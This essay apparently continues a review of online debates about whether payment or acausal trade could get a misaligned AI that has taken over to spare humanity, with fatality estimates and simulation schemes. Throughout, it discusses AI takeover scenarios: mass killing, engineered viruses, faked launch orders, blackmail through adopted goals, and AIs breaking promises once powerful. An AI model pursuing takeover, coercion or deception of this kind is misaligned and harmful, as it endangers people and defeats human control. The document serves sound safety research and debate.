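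Soares conceded part of the argument about simulations but gave a further reason to expect a strange outcome. People often say that if they met an AI that had killed its makers, they would buy the makers back, give them nice things and teach them about friendship. They don't usually add that they would do this only if the dead aliens would have done the same for humans. Soares takes this as a sign that the impulse comes from kindness rather than a binding agreement. If aliens are similar, their treatment of the humans they buy will depend largely on their own tastes, even if some of them are honoring a bargain.

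Greenblatt's point about copying partly addresses this worry, since a strange buyer and a kind one can each have a copy of the same person. That makes it more likely that some copy of her ends up somewhere pleasant. But if the strange buyer runs a million copies and the kind one runs one, nearly all the copies will lead strange lives.

A commenter under Soares's post pointed out that what the aliens would pay for could depend on their views about identity. If they think a person survives only if her body does, they may not want to buy a stored scan, but they would have a reason to pay the AI to keep people physically alive. The AI might not meet the aliens for a hundred million years or more. To protect anyone alive at the time of the takeover, it would have to predict long before that meeting that the aliens would pay more for living people than for scans.

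## Whether the winners would pay, and whether they should

An AI that spares its makers relies on people it has never met to pay when those people are already safe. Unlike aliens who buy stored minds, a civilization that has aligned its own AI gets nothing it can see in return, and it could always use the galaxies it would pay with for something else.

### A promise to one's future self

Matolcsi wanted to promise payment in advance because he expected his motives to change. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he explained that he now fears an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent it seems obviously worth it. But he could imagine being asked for ten "juicy planets" a million years after success, with his friends all alive. By then he might be a total utilitarian who thinks the trade isn't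 worth it. He described the promise as his present self yelling at his future self to bail people out anyway.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi to promise only that he would think carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrived, and pay if it still seemed good. Shlegeris called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and saw no need for stronger promises. Matolcsi agreed that blackmail was a danger, since someone who honors bargains with distant strangers may also be open to their threats. But he worried that if his future self thought carefully with nothing at stake, he would talk himself out of paying.

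Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, doubted that anyone could make the promise, because nothing people do today would bind them after they succeed. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he is ever rich, then ignores the vow as an adult. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known some adults to make such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

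Matolcsi answered that he was asking for much less. If the child solemnly vowed to spend one hundred-millionth of his lifetime earnings on action figures, or three cents out of $3 million, the adult would usually keep the vow.

Dai replied that the same fraction would mean much more to future utilitarians. An extra dollar matters little to a rich person today partly because he has already used up his best opportunities to spend money. People who could turn resources directly into what they ultimately value would not run out of opportunities. One hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 200 galaxies, and a person who could fill them with happy lives would value them much more than we value three cents. Dai allowed that people might pay because they felt they owed something to their former selves, but he expected that future people wouldn't feel this. Another commenter thought this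 was a very strong assertion, because anyone who now says what the far future should contain is hoping for a similar contract with future people.

Dai also found it puzzling that anyone who cares only about the real world would want to bind a later self who knows more about it. Anthony DiGiovanni, who was debating decision theory with him, answered that what the later self has learned changes its incentives. The same is true of the winners, who lose their selfish reason to pay once they know they survived.

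Dai concluded that the argument loses much of its force without a binding promise. How much it loses depends on how likely the winners are to pay anyway. If an AI gives probability *P* to a successful civilization paying, the condition for a deal becomes

*P* × *s* × *y* > *f* × *c*.

Doubt about payment has the same effect as a smaller measure of successful branches, and the civilizations that do pay can make up for it by paying more. Suppose that successful and failed branches have equal measure, and that sparing people loses the AI a hundred-millionth of its universe, which is Matolcsi's upper bound for a year's delay. If payment is certain, the AI breaks even when a successful civilization offers a hundred-millionth of its own universe. If only one successful civilization in a hundred would pay, each one that does has to offer a millionth. That is still affordable, but the discount could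 ruin a deal that was already marginal because success was rare.

After the discussion, Matolcsi settled on a narrower promise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was. If nobody has found a serious new objection by then, and the only sacrifice is a small fraction of the universe, he will argue for something like his scheme and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary. He invited other people who fear AI, but are not strict utilitarians about the long-term future, to post similar promises as a signal to future AIs. These promises aren't binding, but an AI only needs evidence of what people will do, and a promise with sensible conditions may be better evidence than an absolute one that nobody expects its author to keep.

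Greenblatt thinks people should make their likely payment policy clear so that AIs can predict it more easily. He sees little need for a commitment beyond that, and thinks one helps only a person who meets two conditions. First, she must care much less about other universes than about her own. Otherwise she will still want to save people elsewhere after she succeeds, and can pay then. Second, she must treat her own choices as evidence of what others choose, without being updateless. Promising today is then evidence that aliens are making promises that could save her, but once she is safe, keeping the promise gains her nothing she cares about. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) ignores such evidence, and one that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would pay without having promised. Greenblatt prefers a blanket commitment to follow whatever turns out to be the right decision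 theory.

### People who value every galaxy alike

Someone with linear returns to resources should refuse the trade even if it is certain to save an Earth. At Ord's rate, an AI that waits a year loses about three galaxies, so the successful branches have to give it at least three galaxies for each Earth they save, after weighting by measure. By Ord's figures, three galaxies contain at least 150 billion stars, so the trade gives up every world that people could build around those stars to save one. The usual illustration, ten planets for one, greatly understates this loss.

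Soares suspects that value rises faster than resources. In the comments under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he guessed that one big universe is "more than twice as Fun as two small universes", because two people can have more fun in the same room than alone in separate rooms. On this view, the trade would not be worthwhile even without transaction costs. Suppose a civilization's value is the square of its resources. Giving up a hundred-millionth of a universe then loses about two hundred-millionths of its value, while a small, isolated Earth has an even smaller fraction of a universe's value than of its matter.

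A commenter replied that the benefits of company soon stop growing because a person can keep up with only so many others (a limit known as Dunbar's number, often put at about 150), so two rooms with a trillion people each are almost as good as one room with two trillion. Another commenter objected that this confuses whether someone would enjoy meeting a person with whether it is good for that person to exist. Both have a point. If nobody can enjoy the company of a second trillion people, Soares's example gives no reason to think value keeps rising faster than resources. But those people's lives may still be as good as everyone else's, and if they count equally, returns are linear and the trade still loses.

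The trade appeals to people who care about something that extra galaxies can't provide. Matolcsi describes his values as a parliament in which different moral outlooks hold seats. The utilitarian members have no interest in the deal. But the members who don't want his friends and their children to die hold far more than a hundred-millionth of the seats, so he is happy to give up a hundred-millionth of the future to prevent those deaths.

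An anonymous commenter thought these common-sense values were inconsistent. If Matolcsi wants at least one Earth society to continue, the successful branches already give him that. If he wants as many as possible, he should ask for more than one Earth from each AI and shouldn't stop at a billion years. The commenter suspected people intuitively feel that there is only one of them, even while they reason with a theory in which there are many. Matolcsi replied that this was probably right, and that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the past year. But he expects every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent, and he still wants the deal.

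He may have conceded too much. The commenter acknowledged that people could value other things, including that nobody kills the people who already exist. Someone can pull a drowning child from a river without thinking that the world needs as many children as possible. A person who cares about existing people in this way has a consistent reason to want each Earth spared but no reason to ask for extra ones. But she has to regard people in other branches as real and care about them even though she will never meet them.

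### How few people would need to pay

As Matolcsi points out, the people who want to pay can use their own resources and don't have to convince the utilitarians. With an equal division among eight billion people, each would own about two and a half galaxies, and the number who would have to give up their whole share is

8 billion × *c* × *f* / *s*.

Matolcsi gets his figure of 80 people by setting *s* equal to *f* and using his upper bound for *c*. The table extends it to other cases, all for a one-year delay.

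| Branches that succeed | People needed at Ord's rate | People needed at Matolcsi's bound | People needed at the bound if each gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 15 | 720 | 72,000 |
| 1% | 160 | 7,900 | 790,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 80,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 million | 80 million | 8 billion (everyone) |

These are the numbers of donors needed to break even, so an attractive offer would need more. It would also need more if waiting were dangerous for the AI. An added one-in-a-million risk of losing everything would raise the 80 people in the first row to about 8,000. Even then, only one person in a million would have to donate.

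Matolcsi's scheme needs very few donors. The harder requirement is a society that lets them spend galaxies on something most of their neighbors may consider a waste. He doesn't expect resources to be divided exactly equally, and a small group might end up owning everything. He also read Soares as expecting people to converge on one shared set of values, the ones they would hold if they knew more and had thought for longer. If nobody in that future rejects total utilitarianism, or if those who do aren't allowed to act on their values, nobody will pay. Matolcsi said that such a future "doesn't sound very Glorious to me", and he sees at least a decent chance that people will still disagree and be free to act on their own values.

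### Rebuilding people instead of paying for them

Donors might also find a way to help that takes fewer resources. TsviBT asked in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* what Matolcsi's scheme achieves that a much simpler one would not. In the simpler scheme, aligned AIs simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coins to vary the details, and look for people about to die, whether from AI or another cause. They then take those people out of the simulation and let them live in the real world. Habryka similarly wasn't sure he would rather save humanity in other universes than re-create Earth in his own, as a kind of reserve.

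Rebuilding Earth takes one star, while compensating an AI for a year's delay takes three galaxies. The AI doesn't have to agree to the offer or even understand it, so rebuilding would also help people whose AI ignores arguments about simulations. No one can outbid the rescuers, because they do everything in their own territory. Soares added that rescue simulations avoid transaction costs, and that working out which civilization to save may not be much harder than working out what to pay the AI that killed it.

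Whether this is a real substitute depends on what it takes for a person to survive. If a person survives as long as someone, somewhere, continues with her memories and character, she loses nothing by dying in one branch when an accurate copy wakes up in another. TsviBT thought that anyone who accepted this view would only need to ask the AI to kill people painlessly and instantly, and could then simulate them. But even a perfect copy doesn't undo any pain the original suffered.

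Another commenter, James Faville, cares somewhat, for selfish reasons, about what proportion of minds that start out like his end up somewhere very good. A rescue simulation raises this proportion, so it at least partly addresses his concern. But Faville considers it more important to reduce the number of copies that end up somewhere terrible, and adding happy copies doesn't reduce that number.

If survival requires the same body, or an unbroken physical history, the rescuers have made a new person who remembers someone else's life. The original is dead, and only the AI in her own branch could have saved her. Matolcsi seems to lean toward this view, since he would pay an AI much less for running scans of people than for leaving them physically alive.

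The case for a rescue depends on values as well as identity. A total utilitarian values a rebuilt Earth the same as any equally happy planet, so she would choose it over paying an AI but has no reason to prefer it to a planet of entirely new people. Someone who wants human society to continue somewhere could also be satisfied with new people, but someone who objects to the killing itself could not, because the rescue adds lives in one place without preventing deaths in another. Greenblatt thinks this last view is mostly that of common-sense morality. He thinks that by its standards, running simulations for this purpose does little good, but bailing out aliens who would have done the same for us is perfectly normal.

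Soares uses a car crash to test how much a distant rescue means to someone. After the crash, a person could in principle wake up in a rescue simulation, but people who are about to crash don't find this reassuring. He warns that if distant simulations don't feel real to people, they may not feel real to an AI either. An AI that heard humanity was insured might toss quantum coins and spare people in only a minute fraction of its branches. Payers could respond by paying only in proportion to the measure of the branches where people live.

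### What simulators owe to those they create

Rescue simulations have an ethical drawback that Matolcsi's scheme tries to avoid. They have to contain the real people they are meant to save, and these people must live through the approach of their own deaths before anyone rescues them. Matolcsi's simulations include people only to convince the AI, so he would rather use unconscious ones or actors.

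His rule is that simulators should do all they can to ensure that all the beings they create "eventually end up happy that they have been created." If the simulation can't be convincing without conscious people, those people must get an afterlife good enough that even the ones who suffered badly are grateful in the end. He admits that not everyone believes such harms can be made up for. It may also be hard to guarantee gratitude while respecting free will, since simulators this powerful could edit people's minds until they felt grateful.

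It may not be possible to use unconscious people. One commenter argued that philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing, can't exist because the right kind of information processing always comes with consciousness. If so, only actors or an afterlife would satisfy Matolcsi's rule, and filling a whole Earth convincingly would take eight billion actors. His fallback of letting life evolve on physical planets is even harder to justify, since it would involve real animals and people from the beginning. He agrees that simulators would first have to work out how to do it ethically.

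The number of simulations matters here even though an ideal AI would ignore it. A trillion simulations with eight billion conscious people in each would put 8 × 10²¹ people through an AI takeover. The simulators could give each population its own planet afterwards, using only about one in ten billion of the planets within reach (assuming one per star), but the people would still have suffered. A single simulation with a larger payment would harm far fewer people, but many simulations are more likely to persuade an AI that reasons crudely. Matolcsi's preference for many simulations therefore makes sense only if the people in them are not conscious or do end up glad to have lived.

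Soares suggested using aliens who evolved naturally, which would avoid creating anyone. But the watchers would have to stay hidden while a real species lost control of its AI. They couldn't learn how the AI treats its makers if they stepped in before the takeover, but waiting might mean that some makers die when the watchers could have saved them.

The simulators also owe something to the AI, since no actor can take its place. Matolcsi's rule is hardest to apply to an AI that wants only to survive. If such an AI needlessly harms people, the simulators switch it off in at least three cases out of four. He can say that some chance of a long life is better than none, but the AIs they switch off will not end up glad to have been simulated.

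### Paying for something terrible

Matolcsi would look for an acceptable substitute payment when an AI's goals are repugnant, because kindness to the AI can't solve that problem. Finding one is more urgent when the payment has to cover a year's delay, because the donors would then be handing over galaxies.

The condition for a deal shows why a substitute is necessary. An AI with linear returns accepts only if it expects to get more of what it wants in total across all branches. If it wants paperclips, the extra paperclips do no harm. If it wants to make sentient beings suffer, and the donors let it use its payment for that, every deal it accepts increases total suffering. Such a deal would keep the people on one Earth safe but make far more beings suffer.

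The donors therefore need to offer something that the AI values and that they themselves don't abhor. They could also make the larger bargain Matolcsi suggested and pay the AI to give up the worst of its plans throughout its universe.

Such an offer might also attract blackmail. An AI that wants to do something terrible would do it even if no one would pay, so paying it to stop prevents real harm. But an AI that didn't care either way could adopt the same goal, or pretend to have it, to collect the payment. Paying both would give other AIs a reason to make the same threat, so donors would have to study how each AI came by its goals and refuse those that had adopted them for the money. This is a good reason to follow Shlegeris's advice and leave the exact terms until people understand such threats better.

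## What the argument changes in forecasts and present decisions

Nobody can pay a misaligned AI yet, and anyone who might do so would settle the terms long after succeeding at alignment. The argument still matters today if it changes estimates of how many people would die in an AI takeover, or changes what people should do to prevent one.

### Whether "everyone dies" needs a caveat

Matolcsi ends *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* by calling his argument "a pretty strong case against" saying there is a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone. He asks people to stop saying this or explain where he went wrong. Greenblatt agreed and added that an AI might also spare people because it was slightly kind.

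Matolcsi's argument counts more strongly against extinction than against billions of deaths. He would give two planets to an AI that left any human population alive and free, so an AI that had killed most of humanity would still have a reason to stop. The chance of extinction after a takeover falls below 80% if all the reasons for sparing people, taken together, have a better than 20% chance of working.

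Soares is often happy to add that an AI might sell people's brain scans to aliens, but he doesn't think he has to say so every time. He compared this to how people recommend seat belts without adding that death might be impossible because some version of a person always survives. He said such an exotic idea "doesn't belong in every conversation" about deadly events.

The comparison works well for stored brain scans, because the people who were scanned are dead in the ordinary sense, but less well for Matolcsi's deal, which is meant to keep people physically alive. Greenblatt made this point when he told Habryka he doubted that "literally everyone you know dies" was accurate, even for someone who cares only about this universe. Whether a warning should mention the deal then depends on how likely the deal is to work, and Soares thinks its effect is small compared with the effect of sales to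 aliens.

Matolcsi also questioned the sincerity of some warnings. Soares had suggested that survivors might get more value from spending their resources on themselves. Matolcsi replied that people who wouldn't give up a billionth of the future to save children shouldn't invoke those children's deaths in their warnings. This is a fair challenge to the people giving the warnings, but it has little bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

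Greenblatt had a related complaint about two of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He thinks a writer who refutes weak arguments should mention any stronger ones that sound similar. Habryka answered that the weak arguments deserved more attention because they could change what people do now. Matolcsi disagreed, since about half of the decision theory post attacks hopes that don't affect what people do now.

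Habryka also thought the argument for the deal proved too much. A humanity that succeeded at alignment in one world could use its wealth to make almost any prediction about what AIs do in other worlds false. It could even make predictions of slow AI progress come true. He wanted people to understand first that having to buy their lives in this way would already be an atrocity.

Greenblatt suggested warning that a takeover would probably kill billions. Habryka thought this vastly understated the loss, because a few billion deaths would undo only a few decades of population growth, while a takeover would end humanity's future. Greenblatt then proposed saying that a takeover "would eliminate humanity's control over its future" and would also be highly likely to kill billions. That wording is accurate whether or not anyone pays the AI.

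### Estimates of how many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads their minds in a way they would object to on reflection.

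He considers three ways people might die. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

| Cause of death | Chance of killing a large share of people | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% | – |
| The takeover itself | – | 5% | 25% |

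Payment matters most for preventing deaths from industrial expansion. An AI in full control might boil the oceans or dismantle the Earth for material, killing people as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, so even a tiny motive to do so could be enough. He gives an 85% chance that some such motive exists. He also gives a 20% chance that it fails to save people, for instance because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never acts on so small a priority. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves people.

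An AI's motive to spare humans could come from its own preferences or from somebody else's payment. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt weighted the two as "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic". He counts Matolcsi's deal, sales to aliens the AI meets, and evidential cooperation as trade, and gives no separate figure for payments from successful human branches.

He later became slightly less optimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. One part in ten billion makes up for six months of delay at Ord's rate, but less than four days at Matolcsi's upper bound.

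These figures give a rough idea of how much his forecast depends on trade. If the two motives were independent and both conditions held, the chance of having at least one would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 84%.

Allowing for the 20% chance of failure leaves 67%. Without trade, the same calculation gives 28%. The true difference is probably smaller, because the conditions may not hold and because, as Greenblatt agrees, the two motives are correlated. If people turned out not to care about rescuing one another, he would expect less from both motives.

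Other readers thought trade was much less likely to save anyone. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog put the chance of being saved by payment from successful human branches at about 1%, because there would be too few of them to offer much, and by payment from aliens at 5–10%. A LessWrong commenter would have put survival through trade below 1% if not for doubts about their own reasoning. The highest bidder might want frozen copies of people or a pleasant zoo, and stored minds would appeal to the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the winning bid were for something nearly as bad as killing people. Because these estimates differ so much and no evidence settles them, the deal is a better reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain than to accept any particular probability.

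Payment avoids one objection to relying on kindness. A commenter pointed out that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about Earth may still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to spend a small fraction of its resources on people however rich it became. With payment, the AI doesn't have to care about people at all, because sparing them gets it more of what it does value.

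### What people would still lose

Small payments would do little to restrain an AI that is still fighting for control. By Greenblatt's estimates, the takeover itself would still kill a quarter of humanity on average, or about two billion people, even if the payments prevented every death from industrial expansion.

Some commenters expected more deaths. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity might release an engineered virus to stop people from launching missiles or building a rival AI. Another feared that an AI would start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt replied that human coups kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI might do better by gaining power gradually, since mass killing could provoke a stronger response. Critics objected that an AI, unlike a coup leader, doesn't need a population to rule. This weakens the comparison, though an AI that still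 depended on human allies would have a reason for restraint. Failed takeovers could also kill many people, and a larger number of rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths.

A small payment might also keep people alive only in poor conditions. Greenblatt notes that an AI could keep people in shelters while it destroyed the biosphere. He thinks preserving the Earth would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so payers could insist on it, as Matolcsi does.

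Even if everyone survived on an intact Earth, the AI would permanently control nearly everything else. Matolcsi writes that if more resources mean more value, losing the rest of the universe is "still a huge tragedy". Greenblatt wasn't sure that most people would find this loss extremely bad if humans eventually controlled the solar system. But he considers a takeover worse than human extinction in a pandemic, because primates would probably then evolve into another intelligent species, and he would trust its civilization more than the AIs.

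### A multiplier on success

Habryka calls trade with AIs in other branches a "potential multiplier on our success". The condition for a deal, *s* × *y* > *f* × *c*, shows why. If the paying branches have no measure, *s* is zero and so is the payment, however generous people would have been. An updateless AI might count successes that never happened, but nobody could pay it if success was never possible.

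When *s* is above zero, each successful branch can save at most *y* / *c* failed branches of equal measure. The share of branches where people survive is therefore at most

*s* × (1 + *y* / *c*),

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose successful branches pay a millionth of their resources and sparing people delays an AI by a year. Each successful branch can then save 5,000 others at Ord's rate, or 100 at Matolcsi's bound. The table assumes that every AI accepts a break-even offer and that nobody dies in the takeover.

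| Branches that succeed | Branches where people survive, at Ord's rate | Branches where people survive, at Matolcsi's bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

The deal saves lives but slightly reduces the share of all resources that people control, from *s* to *s* × (1 − *y*). For Habryka, who cares mainly about the long-term future, the best course is therefore still to make alignment more likely to succeed. Matolcsi agrees that people should try to prevent a takeover in the normal way and not become complacent.

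Habryka's claim is weaker for someone who cares only about whether people now alive survive. In the last row, everyone already survives, so raising the success rate from 1% to 2% would save nobody. In the second row, each additional successful branch saves up to 5,000 others. A higher success rate is never worse, but working toward it can become more or less valuable relative to other ways of saving lives, such as preventing a pandemic, where there is nobody to pay. Greenblatt similarly thinks these arguments should make AI takeover less of a concern under common-sense morality.

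He doesn't expect this to change much in practice. In his Redwood Research notes, he writes that people should probably act much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to keep humanity from losing control of the future, since that would happen in both cases.

If an AI should suspect that it is in a simulation, so should we. Matolcsi accepts this but can't identify anything that simulators would want from people beyond ordinary good behavior. He suggests being especially nice to young AIs, since their descendants might be running the simulation. Greenblatt thinks the possibility of being in a simulation should make almost no difference to someone who already works on the long-term future and has a sensible decision theory and roughly linear returns.

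### Bargains with AIs in this world

A bargain with an AI that people have already built would affect present decisions more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against relying on such a bargain. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a company whose rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the company's own AI. The company's AI offers to share the universe if the company lets it grow powerful first.

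The supplement argues that the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake, and that nobody could punish it for breaking one once it became superintelligent. People also couldn't tell a sincere AI from a dishonest or mistaken one, as with Soares's AI in a locked box. The supplement concludes that a superintelligence won't give up resources, "even in small quantities", to keep such a promise.

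This is a strong objection to trusting an AI's word, but it doesn't rule out payment from successful branches, where a superintelligence would do the checking. The supplement allows that two superintelligences could reach a deal by reading each other's minds. It describes FairBot, a program that examines another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Researchers at MIRI proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs.

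The supplement raises a problem for Matolcsi's demand that a young AI bind itself before it becomes much smarter. It warns that a weaker AI may sincerely make a promise that its more capable successor doesn't keep, much as adults ignore promises they made at age four. Matolcsi's simulators can check whether the binding lasts, but they can't correct a mistake made by an AI in a failed branch.

*AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, suggests rewarding AIs for not taking over. If an AI confesses a risky plan to seize power, people should reward it according to its own values. The reward comes from people in the same world who are still in control, so it requires no acausal trade.

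In the post's thought experiment, humanity can either keep the solar system and a dozen more stars for certain, or gamble them on a chance of winning the whole universe. Someone who values every additional star equally should gamble if the chance of winning is above roughly one in 3 × 10²¹, assuming 4 × 10²² reachable stars. But the post's author would refuse at small and even fairly large chances, and isn't sure about accepting at 50% or more, because extinction seems far worse than having only a few stars. An AI with similar preferences might forgo a takeover attempt in exchange for a modest but reliable reward.

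How much people would have to offer an AI depends on how it values resources. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. If it valued resources linearly, it would want at least 10% of the universe to give up the attempt, but if it valued them by their square root, 1% would be enough.

The AI would also have to believe the offer. The post suggests looking for inexpensive ways to give current models what they want, because later AIs may predict how people will treat them from how people treated earlier models. Matolcsi also thinks that if humanity succeeds, it should reward the AIs that worked for it with planets or even percentages of the universe.
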